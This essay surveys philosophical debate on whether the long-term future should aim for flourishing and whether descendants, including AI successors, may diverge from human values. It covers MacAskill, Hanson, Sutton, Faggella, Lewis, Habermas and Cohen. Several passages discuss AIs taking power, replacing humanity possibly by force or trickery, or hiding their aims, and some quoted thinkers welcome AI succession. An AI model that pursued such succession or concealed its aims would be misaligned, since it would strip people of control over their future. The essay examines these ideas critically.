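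MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (finm is Moorhouse's username), apply this to the common-sense utopia. They compare a guarantee of that utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their own intuition strongly favours the utopia, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. Someone could agree that the gamble is the better prospect and still think it wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

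MacAskill replies to the complaint about good futures that a future can be wonderful in absolute terms and still achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible. A medieval peasant might have mistaken a rich country today for Cockaigne, the mythical land of plenty, but no such country is close to perfect. He thinks we should use this fraction to decide where to put effort, so raising it from 50 to 60 per cent matters exactly as much as raising it from zero to 10 per cent.

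That deals with the tone of the percentages but not with the intuition behind the complaint. Readers who trust their judgment about the gamble more than the arguments against it should score the utopia far above 10 per cent. If they also expect survival to lead to something like that utopia, their *F* is high, and survival may be the larger problem. The scale is also awkward because its top is an outcome that only one possible history in 10,000 would reach or exceed. If that outcome turned out to be ten times better than anyone had thought, *F* would fall to about a tenth of its former value, even though the future we could expect would be as good as before.

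### Neglect and difficulty

MacAskill and Trammell compare problems by their scale, neglect, and tractability, which is how much progress extra effort would bring.

They expect flourishing to remain the more neglected problem, because most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while hardly anyone cares as much about preventing a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that killed them all. Actual spending is far lower, but clear warnings could increase it. Bentham's Bulldog reckons that only about ten people work specifically on securing a near-best future in the long term.

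The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether fear of death is so dependable, pointing out in a comment on the forum that people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. MacAskill answered that people care far more about not dying in the next ten years, and almost never knowingly take a 5 per cent risk of it. Another commenter, David Mathers, replied that a catastrophe does not require everyone to misjudge their own interests. If one careless developer can endanger the world, the others' caution may not be enough to save it. I agree that individuals' fear of death does not guarantee that a group will act on it.

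Tractability is where MacAskill thinks the argument is weakest, and it is his reason for claiming only that flourishing is a priority of the same order. With Trammell, he sets out several grounds for pessimism:

- Warning people about a danger they already fear is easier than making them care about something new, and some improvements, such as rights for artificial minds, would go against the interests of people now alive.
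- A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers, but rules for space or for artificial minds need wide agreement.
- Many of the decisions lie further in the future, so early work may turn out to be irrelevant or have effects that nobody foresaw.
- New fields take years to mature, and the important decisions may come first.

They reply that ten years ago there was almost no useful work to fund on engineered pathogens or the risk of AI taking power. They were sceptical themselves, but research and new organisations proved them wrong. This is encouraging, but people remember the fields that succeeded, and it is hard to know how many others failed.

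They roughly estimate that the scale of the flourishing problem is about 100 times that of survival. They think it is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel. Multiplying the three estimates would make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable at the margin as work on survival. They conclude only that it is at least comparably valuable, which seems wise given how little anyone knows about tractability.

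Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the forum, objected that if value is so fragile that the future would reach only a ten-billionth of its potential, even a tenfold improvement leaves it at a billionth. He thought far more was at stake in worlds where things tend to go right, and that the useful work there is to prevent disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, that would stop them from going right. MacAskill replied that this depends on how many things must go right. Shulman would be correct if there were 100 such factors, but perhaps not if there were five. MacAskill agreed that worlds where later people come to recognise and pursue what is good deserve extra weight. The argument for flourishing therefore works best for middling values of *F*, low enough to leave room for improvement but not so low that improvement is hopeless.

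A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that if the danger is greatest in the next few years, people could deal with survival now and turn to flourishing later. The author partly agreed, but only on the assumption that the less urgent work will get attention later.

### Which views of population accept the conclusion

Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss three kinds of theory. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some positive level, and subtract for lives below it. Variable-value views combine the total with the average, so that extra people add less and less.

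Suppose one future has 100 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 90, and another has 10 trillion, each with a wellbeing of 30. The variable-value formula here multiplies average wellbeing by *n* / (*n* + 100), where *n* is the population in billions.

| Theory | 100 billion people at 90 | 10 trillion people at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 9,000 | 300,000 |
| Critical level of 40 | 5,000 | −100,000 |
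| Variable value | 45 | 29.7 |

On the total view, the smaller future has 3 per cent of the value of the larger one. With a critical level of 40, the larger future is worse than if nobody had lived. All three theories can therefore imply that the value of the future depends on much more than survival, even though they rank the possible futures completely differently.

Not all of these theories make *F* low. If extra people soon add almost nothing, a small and happy civilisation could be close to the best possible. A commenter, Oscar D, proposed a theory of this kind, similar to an earlier one by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. MacAskill replied that if the theory counts everyone in the universe, humanity's contribution is too small for the levelling-off to matter, so more people would still mean proportionally more value. If it counts only the difference humanity makes, it faces other objections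 and probably implies that near-term extinction would be good, because terrible futures could be much worse than the best ones are good.

Other critics also worry about that last possibility. JackM pointed out that survival is good only if the future it leads to is good. Brobin (2026), in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects to scoring each factor between 0 and 1, because a future full of suffering animals or mistreated artificial minds could be worse than nothing. MacAskill and Trammell's model allows a negative *F*, but they assume that *F* is positive. MacAskill takes the worst futures seriously and tentatively gives suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness, but he suspects that gaining more good is usually the higher priority. Someone with a more pessimistic estimate would have less reason to promote survival and at least as much reason to care about the future's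 quality.

Others see no loss in extinction for a different reason. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. A painless extinction would then be bad only for those alive when it happened. Someone who holds this view would reject the scale that runs from extinction at 0 to the best future at 1, but they could still care how future lives go. If people are going to be alive in the year 2500 anyway, it seems better for them to be free than enslaved.

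### People who would not otherwise exist

It is hard to say for whom a better future would be better. Which people exist depends on which sperm meets which egg, so any large change in how a society lives soon changes who is born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Suppose a society can either conserve its resources or use them up, which would make life slightly better for two centuries but leave a much poorer world afterwards. By then, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If the poorer descendants still have lives worth living, using up the resources seems to be worse for nobody, because they would not have existed under conservation. Yet most people think there is a strong objection to doing so.

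Radical change makes the problem worse, because a choice may determine what kinds of beings exist as well as which individuals do. If engineers design an artificial mind to enjoy serving them, it can hardly complain that they should have made it love independence, because a mind with such a different character would arguably have been a different mind.

Parfit himself replied that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. He held that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. MacAskill and Trammell's model relies on impersonal comparisons of this kind. These comparisons are harder when the numbers differ, because simply adding up wellbeing implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this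 the Repugnant Conclusion. But a person can accept his principle for equal numbers without deciding how to compare unequal ones, and so can care about the quality of future lives while staying neutral about extinction.

Other philosophers keep the idea that a wrong must have a victim. James Woodward argued that an act can violate people's rights even if they owe their existence to it, and Seana Shiffrin argued that an act can harm people without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. These arguments apply well to people born under a tyranny or minds created as property, but less well to a future that is merely shallow, where everyone is content and nobody's rights are violated.

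Caspar Hare suggested that people can care about whoever fills a role, rather than about a particular individual. A transport minister who makes cars safer wants next year's passengers to suffer less harm, whoever they turn out to be. Similarly, people now could want "our descendants" to live well without having any particular descendants in mind. David Boonin instead accepts that choices like the one about resources are not wrong. Anyone who agrees with him loses one reason for preferring a splendid future to a mediocre one, but still has reason to prevent lives so bad that it would be better never to have lived them.

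Very long lives would reduce the problem. If people alive when a society chooses its institutions can expect another 500 years, many of them will live under the results, and a bad choice will be worse for them in the ordinary sense.

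## The view that descendants should be free to become what they choose

MacAskill and his co-authors want people today to improve the future, partly by influencing what later people care about. The economist Robin Hanson thinks we should mostly leave that to our descendants. He expects them to become very strange by our standards, whether biological or artificial, and he would rather accept this than the downsides of preventing it.

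Hanson defends this view in three conversations, with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace raises the most serious objection, that descendants who feel nothing, or who pursue nothing we can see as good, would not be worth having, however many there were.

### Strange descendants with or without AI

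Hanson starts from three premises:

1. Humans are culturally plastic, so people raised in different cultures can come to value very different things.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

Hanson concludes that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, even if nobody ever builds an artificial mind. If cultural change sped up fiftyfold, the next 40 years would bring as much of it as 2,000 years at today's pace. Someone who lived through those years would end up among people at least as foreign to them as we would be to an ancient Roman, and those people would hold most of the power. He therefore thinks most fear of AI is really fear of the future, which AI has made easier to picture.

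Grace doubts the historical claim, because she suspects that core values such as happiness have changed much less than the means people use to pursue them. The third premise is also uncertain, since it relies on a kind of growth forecast that has already been wrong about timing. But a slower pace would only postpone Hanson's conclusion.

Aaronson thinks the pace of change matters. People may accept a 1 per cent change in values each generation, even though only 37 per cent of the original values would remain after 100 generations. He shares few interests with his two-year-old self, yet he identifies with that child through all the selves in between. An abrupt takeover would break that kind of chain and give people much less chance to influence whoever replaced them. Hanson replies that AI will also change continuously, with each version much like the last. But if a new version appeared every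 month and kept 99 per cent of the previous one's values, less than 1 per cent of the original values would remain after 40 years. People who lived through all of it might take little comfort in each step being small.

Hanson also thinks "we" could adapt to an economy that doubled every year. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson answers that he means whoever dominates the economy at the time, which may not include anyone now alive.

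### Raising children and designing computers

Even if Hanson's prediction is right, it does not follow that people should accept the result. Someone who expects future values to be horrifying could just as well conclude that we need more control over them.

To argue for accepting change, Hanson first compares our descendants to children. Parents raise their children to resemble them in many ways, but let them choose some things for themselves. We chose what to become, and he thinks it would be unfair to deny our descendants the same choice. They will inherit our civilisation much as grandchildren inherit property, and may ignore our instructions about what to do with it.

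Mowshowitz replies that there is a wide gap between being sad about what a grandchild does and wishing the grandchild had never been born. He asks how bad artificial descendants would have to be before Hanson wished nobody had made them. Hanson would decide by asking whether he would have preferred humanity to live somewhat longer and then die out. He finds this very hard to judge, but says that a vast, uniform future with no complexity would disappoint him.

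In *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a discussion of the Grace conversation, one reader argues that upbringing works because the structure of the human brain limits what children can learn to be. An artificial mind without those limits might respond to the same upbringing quite differently. Another reader answers that present AIs also learn by imitating people, so what matters is whether anyone can instil human values in them at all. Hanson expects developers to succeed, because AIs that act as if they share our values will sell better.

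Designing a mind also differs from raising a child because the designer has to give the mind some starting values, which it will use to decide what to become. Suppose engineers could build a mind that enjoys having its opinions challenged or one that despises criticism. They could leave either one free, but the two would probably make very different choices. So even designers who respect their creations' freedom have to decide what kind of creations to make.

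Hanson also compares the future to computers. Suppose people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, or had spent 20 years thinking before they built any more. He believes they would have learned little, because people often need to make things to understand them. Grace points out that the engineers of 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Hanson agrees, but says they did not try to bind everyone who came later. This is a good argument against detailed plans for the distant future, but a weaker one against caution, because people in 1960 could switch off a computer that disappointed them, while people today might not be able to do the same with descendants more powerful than themselves.

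According to a reply in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence*, human generations differ in their values, but the young do not typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate the old. Hanson would rely on law. He says someone moving to a foreign country should care more about whether its legal system is stable and protects property than about whether its inhabitants share their values. Aaronson disagrees, and gives the example of a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s. A country's laws might have looked acceptable then, but its culture would also have mattered, because laws and culture change together. He doubts that any law would protect us from beings with alien values if they became powerful enough.

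### The charge of partiality

Hanson suspects that people who fear artificial descendants are simply favouring their own kind. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes their fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

Hanson develops the charge in *Fertile Factions*. A faction is a group that people favour because its members resemble them. It is "fertile" if its members carry more of a supporter's genes or memes (ideas and habits that spread by copying) than other people do. Nations, religions and professions are fertile factions, so evolution can directly favour a habit of supporting them. A generation is not a fertile faction, because the next generation will carry the same genes and memes. Hanson thinks people learned to support particular fertile factions and then mistakenly extended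 the habit to any group of people like themselves.

His main example is a faction of Earth-dwellers who forbid anyone to leave, fearing that settlers in space would one day dominate the solar system. Suppose 10 billion people live on Earth and 10 million of them, or one in 1,000, follow a certain religion. If another 90 billion people live in space and the religion is equally common there, it keeps its share and has ten times as many followers. If it is only half as common in space, its share falls to about one in 1,800, but it still has 55 million followers. A ban would therefore protect only the religion's share of the population, and only if its followers expected to do worse than average in space.

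Hanson applies the same reasoning to "mirror" humans, whose molecules would be mirror images of ours. They would be immune to ordinary diseases but would need special food. He also applies it to artificial minds, which he calls "literally our descendants" in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He uses "genes" to mean anything that codes for the behaviour of people and their descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least 10,000 years. In his view, if AIs learn to value laughter, friendship and democracy, and pass these values on to the AIs they build, they will be carrying on our lineage.

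A reader of *Fertile Factions* objects that artificial minds might share none of our memes or mental features, in which case supporting them would help end ours. Mowshowitz defends partiality on similar grounds. He thinks the difference between biological and artificial minds is a good guide to other differences he cares about.

Aaronson objects that facts about evolution cannot settle which kinds of partiality people ought to have, because that is a moral question. He also distinguishes wanting one's group to dominate from wanting it to continue existing, and many people who reject the first would accept the second. Hanson concedes elsewhere that people may decide not to care much about winning the evolutionary game. The charge of partiality is therefore a fair challenge to people who object only to successors being made of metal, but it does not answer Grace, who would object just as much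 to biological descendants who felt nothing.

### From one song to something like music

Hanson also asks what people want to preserve. Someone who loves a song might not mind if it disappeared, as long as people still liked hip hop. They might give up hip hop if people still liked music, and even give up music if people still enjoyed something similarly complex, difficult and impressive that left room for skill and expression. A change that would be a disaster for someone who wants to preserve something specific may not matter to someone whose goal is more abstract.

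| What someone really cares about | A change they could accept | A change they would regret |
|---|---|---|
| One song | New singers perform it | Everyone forgets it |
| Hip hop | Everyone forgets the song | Listeners abandon the genre |
| Music | Listeners abandon hip hop | Nobody makes music |
| Something like music | A demanding art of smell replaces music | Nobody practises any demanding art for pleasure |

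Hanson knows of no principle for choosing a rung. Economists can infer what people value from their choices, but he says this gives clear results only for options similar to ones people have faced, and nobody has had to choose between music and an art of smell. People also have trouble telling which of their goals are fundamental. They may not know whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money.

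Grace answers that people have reason to preserve whatever they value, even if they cannot identify it exactly. She would accept a change in which foods she enjoys, but would still want there to be some. She also imagines a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger keeps rising, and is sure that it would lack whatever she cares about. Her answer seems right, since someone can be unsure which rung of the ladder they are on and still reject a future with no songs, no music and nothing like music. The ladder is a good reason to tolerate many changes, but it does not require anyone to accept all of them.

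Hanson expects our descendants to keep some form of laughter, love and law, because these serve a purpose. Values that are only by-products of adaptation, which he calls "spandrels", don't have this reason to survive. If music turned out to be a spandrel, people who care about it could not count on usefulness to preserve it.

### One solar system or a million galaxies

Hanson argues for accepting strange descendants largely because of the consequences of preventing them. Societies that refuse to change have tended to lose out to those that allow it, so keeping everyone's values close to ours would require some form of world government. That government would also have to stop people from leaving the solar system, because nobody could coordinate a civilisation spread across many stars. He expects such a confined civilisation to decay slowly, and calls it "quiet" because distant observers would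 never notice it.

The alternative is a "loud" civilisation, whose descendants would fill the nearest million galaxies over the next billion years and eventually meet other civilisations like it. These descendants would be very weird by our standards, but he prefers this future to the quiet one. He thinks the rejection of nuclear power, which could have given people ten times as much energy, is already a small example of the quiet path. Aaronson agrees that stopping nuclear power was a mistake, although some of the most thoughtful people of the 1970s supported the decision.

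Mowshowitz accepts that world government would be dangerous, but would take the risk to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good. Grace suggests delaying change until people have more control over future values. Hanson doubts that a delay would make much difference in the long run. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thinks a delay could matter if people used it to learn how to judge which changes in values are desirable. A pause of 1,000 years would be only a millionth of the billion years Hanson has in mind. The reader admits that the pause might never end. This is the more serious worry, because the institutions that imposed it might not want to give up their power.

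Lantz observes that Hanson and the people most afraid of AI may be worried about the same kind of thing. Both fear a form of lock-in, in which a civilisation drifts into a state it cannot leave. They disagree about whether trying to control descendants or failing to control them is more likely to cause it.

There may also be options between the two civilisations. Hanson thinks some of our legacies will last, just as early choices about where to build cities and how to design programming languages have. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to think about which legacies to secure. Hanson answers that we have limited influence over the future and should be careful how we use it, because locking things in too early can prevent improvements. By this point they disagree mainly about how much to lock in, and when.

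### Heirs who feel nothing

The size of the loud civilisation counts in its favour only if the lives in it are worth something. Grace contrasts a person who enjoys what they do with a process that behaves the same way but has no experiences and only makes a number go up. A million galaxies of such processes would seem no better to her than one.

Hanson thinks people could avoid this outcome cheaply. If customers care whether AIs have experiences, developers will add them. He guesses that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for a cook or chauffeur who had experiences than for one who felt nothing. Grace thinks some might prefer the one who felt nothing. They wouldn't need to feel guilty about overworking it. She also doubts that developers can simply add conscious joy.

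A deeper problem with Hanson's market argument is that customers could pay only for the appearance of experience, since, as he tells Grace, nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. A developer who produced that appearance without the experience could charge the same price. Hanson suggests that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious is to make it conscious. He may be right, but on his own account nobody could check. And once AIs were building other AIs for their own purposes, human customers would have no say in how those AIs were made.

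Descendants could also have experiences and still pursue nothing good. Hanson hopes for a future with many complex parts that interact in interesting ways, but a society devoted to cruelty could meet that standard. It could have elaborate laws, competing methods of torture and a rich literature. Aaronson finds it hard to imagine a being clever enough to take over the world yet completely uninteresting, but he does not rule it out.

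### What selection would favour

Hanson's prediction in *On Evolved Values* is more disturbing. He expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they value having more descendants. Evolution selects roughly for creatures that do whatever leaves the most descendants in the long run. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they barely understand, but a simple, abstract goal may guide action better than old habits in the varied and changing conditions our descendants will face.

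He thinks this holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under almost any institutions. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people good at gaining influence over that government. If mobs punished anyone who broke their rules, selection would favour people who pleased the mob. Even if whole communities reproduced as single units, the successful ones would still be those that valued reproduction.

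Suppose two groups start equal in size. One grows by 2 per cent a generation, while the other spends some of its resources on art and grows by 1 per cent. After 1,000 generations, the art lovers make up only about one in 19,000 of the population, but there are some 21,000 times as many of them as at the start. If resources are plentiful, the future contains far more art than the present. If resources are limited, the faster-growing group may crowd out the art lovers.

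Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this result is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would again take a strong world government, and it would work only until we met expanding aliens. The civilisation would meanwhile risk rotting, and he thinks these drawbacks are too great. He allows that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values, though such an arrangement could be hard to sustain.

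The comparison with children fits this prediction badly. If selection determines what later beings value, those who choose differently will become a shrinking share of the population, and in the long run their choices will have little effect on the outcome. The prediction also weakens Hanson's assurance that love and laughter will survive, because beings who cared only about having descendants would keep love and laughter only as long as these helped them do so.

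### Advocates of artificial heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and described them as "ourselves in more potent form". The computer scientist Richard Sutton, known for his work on how machines learn from rewards, also welcomes artificial successors. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable:

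1. No government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. People can have children without understanding how minds work, whereas designers who understand intelligence can deliberately change it. Sutton admits the outcome could be good or bad, but encourages people to see it positively. He says we can choose whether to regard designed beings as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

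Patel accepts all four steps but does not find kinship reassuring. If we expected the next generation of humans to be Nazis, he says, we would worry about handing power to them. He also thinks a bad present is not enough reason to favour change. A Russian unhappy with the tsar would have wanted to know whether to expect something like the Industrial Revolution or the Bolshevik Revolution. Patel thinks parents should teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning their careers, and that people could treat AIs the same way. When Sutton asks whether any values are universal, Patel doubts it but says parents can still give their children a good education.

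Sutton adds that change should be voluntary, a condition that could rule out the succession he expects. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably require force or trickery. He accepts that some later version of humanity might choose to hand over power, but thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and together. He also warns against assuming that whichever succession happens by default will be good just because some succession might be desirable.

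### Conditions on a worthy successor

Some advocates would welcome only certain successors. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, defining a worthy successor as a being with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other traits, which is disputed because a being could be extremely capable and have no experiences.

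Consciousness is central to Faggella's fuller argument. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and suggests that AI might carry it much further. If the AI were conscious, this would answer half of Grace's objection. Vox replies that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. But a conscious successor would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it. Others at Faggella's 2025 symposium required less of a successor. A researcher from a large AI company said that humans need not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But few people would be happy to leave the universe to a library, which also preserves human writing.

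Faggella's interviews show how widely ideas of a successor differ. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that present civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to one that adapts better. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's candidate is a whole civilisation. Faggella does not welcome every succession, and in *AI After Us* he and the writer Robert Wright (2026) discuss some to avoid.

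*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) sets out more definite conditions. Before AIs take over most important decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. The AIs should also be good at moral philosophy, have coherent preferences, and be willing to change their values in response to good reasons. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they face, and have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company.

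Hanson would probably doubt that such AIs could last. He thinks arguments rarely change values, and his theory of selection implies that AIs devoted to doing good would lose ground to AIs devoted to multiplying. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters also let others decide for them. But unlike voters, who can remove representatives who disappoint them, humans might be unable to remove successors far more powerful than themselves.

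## The view that human life should stay recognisably human

Hanson, Sutton and Faggella would all let human life give way to something else, though under different conditions. Other thinkers want our descendants to remain recognisably human, for several unrelated reasons. Some fear the power that one generation would gain over the next. Some want to protect equality, and others think people should keep what they value even when they could have something better. They may also disagree about which descendants would be human enough.

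### New powers over later people

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier moral thinkers could assume that an act mostly affected people nearby, and that nature, including human nature, would survive whatever anyone did. Technology now lets people damage the whole living world, with harm that builds up over generations. People can also use it on themselves to lengthen life, control behaviour or alter genes. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

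He used "genuine" to mean more than survival and contentment. He thought people should protect their descendants' capacity for responsibility even more than their happiness, so a cheerful population that drugs had made incapable of moral choice would fail his test, but descendants with unfamiliar bodies might pass. He was wary of very long lives, though, because a society in which hardly anyone died would have little room for children, who see the world afresh. He also thought people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones when humanity's whole future is at stake.

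In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about who would hold such powers. He argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. If one generation learned to give its descendants any character it liked, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even with wonderful machines. Even within that generation, a few hundred people would probably make the decisions.

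Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they used to pass on a morality that bound them too, as old birds teach young birds to fly. He called this morality the Tao and believed that cultures everywhere had recognised it. His "conditioners" would instead decide what kind of conscience later people would have, and would shape them for purposes they knew nothing about, as a poultry-keeper does with chicks.

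Carlsmith agrees that if there is an objective morality, it would be terrible to lose sight of it, but he thinks Lewis never seriously considers the possibility that there is none. He also points out that democracy would not remove the problem, because if all eight billion people now alive chose the values of a trillion later people, fewer than one in 100 of those affected would have had a say.

Lewis's argument doesn't protect human biology as such. He might accept descendants with strange bodies if they still followed the Tao, but he would not accept ordinary-looking people with engineered consciences. His argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to preserve human nature by making change impossible, because a generation that permanently forbade its descendants to alter themselves would also be ruling over them.

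### Designed children and unequal adults

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), applies a similar worry to the relationship between parents and their child. If parents choose a child's genetic traits, he argues, the child cannot regard herself as the undivided author of her own life. She cannot argue with her genes or reject them as an adult, as she could with what her parents taught her. The relationship is also permanently one-sided, because the child cannot design her parents in return. Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

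One objection is that nobody chooses their own genes. Habermas answers that genes chosen by parents are different because they reflect the parents' intentions for the child. Suppose two sisters have the same genes for perfect pitch, one by luck and the other by design. Either can refuse to play the piano. The second knows what her parents hoped for, but so does a child whose parents made her practise for four hours a day from the age of three, and that upbringing may be harder to escape. Habermas's argument seems most convincing against designs that narrow what a child can want, such as a gene for obedience. It has little force against adults who choose to alter themselves, even if they become something nobody would call human.

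In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama worries about political equality. He thinks equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share, which he calls Factor X. In his view, it consists of reason, language, emotion and other typical human traits together, rather than any one of them. If some people altered themselves enough to stop sharing that nature, they might claim greater rights than everyone else, who could no longer give their best reply, that all of them share the same nature.

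But sharing a nature with their slaves did not stop slave owners from denying them rights. A shared nature may not be necessary for rights either. Many philosophers hold that the capacity for good or bad experiences is enough to make a being matter morally, as Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. If they are right, altered and unaltered people would both matter. Fukuyama could reply that the powerful may not act on this principle. That worry is serious for a society where only some people are altered, but much less so for one whose members all change together, since they might come to share a new nature.

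Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what is now possible. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that what is worth valuing depends partly on what kind of being you are. A runner who trains hard enough to take ten minutes off her marathon time gains something she understands and cares about. If new legs let her finish in 20 minutes, she would beat everyone, but might lose the struggle and companionship that made running worthwhile for her. Agar accepts more moderate enhancements, and in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he argues that a smaller improvement can be worth more to us than a larger one.

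The runner might come to love whatever people with such legs do instead, and there may be goods that humans cannot yet reach. Agar can answer that the runner has little reason now to give up what she loves for something that means nothing to her. This answer works better for people already alive than for their descendants. A child born with the new legs would have no human running career to lose, though her parents might regret being unable to share her life.

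### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing egalitarian political philosopher, defended a conservative attitude to valuable things. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes it as a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used the same rare material to make an Eve that everyone agreed was more beautiful. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should approve, but Cohen would keep the David because he values the statue itself as well as its beauty. He also thinks people can value a thing for its connection with them, as someone might value an old wedding dress, and that they should accept some things as given.

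Cohen applied this to human beings. He imagined a man gradually replacing his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene ghastly. He did not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, perhaps not even envy, because they are "part of the package" that makes us the creatures we cherish. His argument does not require that evolution produced the best possible beings. If our features had been different, we would have had reason to keep those instead.

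The bias in favour of existing things has limits. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as a rule that people should replace *x* with *y* only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*), the extra weight *x* has because it exists. Suppose *x* is worth 100 and existing things get an extra 10 per cent. A replacement worth 108 is not good enough, but one worth 115 is. If someone wrongly makes the 108 replacement anyway, it gets its own bonus of 10.8, so people should no longer replace it with the one worth 115. People could therefore be right to oppose a modest change to humanity and, once it had happened, right to defend the result.

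The rule also seems to favour large changes over small ones, while most conservatives prefer the reverse. Cohen can reply that a small change often replaces nothing. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it is without having to stay exactly as it is. The college could install plumbing without losing its identity, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle could change what the college is.

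Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu doubt that "human nature" exists in the way a statue does. Particular people exist, but people not yet conceived have no features yet to preserve. They also suspect that history explains much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. If Michelangelo had finished the Eve yesterday and could turn it into something better today, destroying it would seem much less objectionable than destroying the David. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, likewise observes that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. If history is what matters, changed descendants who continued our history might keep much of what Cohen wanted to protect.

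Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias by people's attachment to the things that make up their lives. Losing those things is painful, and someone always looking for an upgrade will rarely be content. This is plausible, but our descendants would presumably be attached to their own condition too. They would then have as good a reason not to reverse a transformation as people now have to hesitate before it.

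Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and Mogensen questions whether humanity qualifies. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that over the past 500 years human activity has driven species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians extinct at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions. A consistent conservative has to mourn those species too, and might welcome descendants who destroyed less.

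### Who could carry on for us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, although nobody alive dies any sooner. He thinks many people would then see less point in medical research, politics and art. In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen explains that for Scheffler we are attached to a form of life with a particular culture and history, not merely to a biological species.

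On this view, artificial minds that still sang our songs and argued about our books might continue more of what we value than biological humans who had forgotten them. Knutzen objects that if each generation only wants its own values to last, a culture that never changed would do just as well. People who value progress will want more than a culture that lasts, but Scheffler's account gives progress no importance of its own.

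In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that anyone who recognises this will care whether it continues. As Mogensen points out, this explains why people want humanity to continue without wanting as many humans as possible. It also seems to leave room for changed descendants, since beings who kept these capacities in another form could have much the same claim to be preserved. Someone as attached to particular things as Cohen was might still call them replacements.

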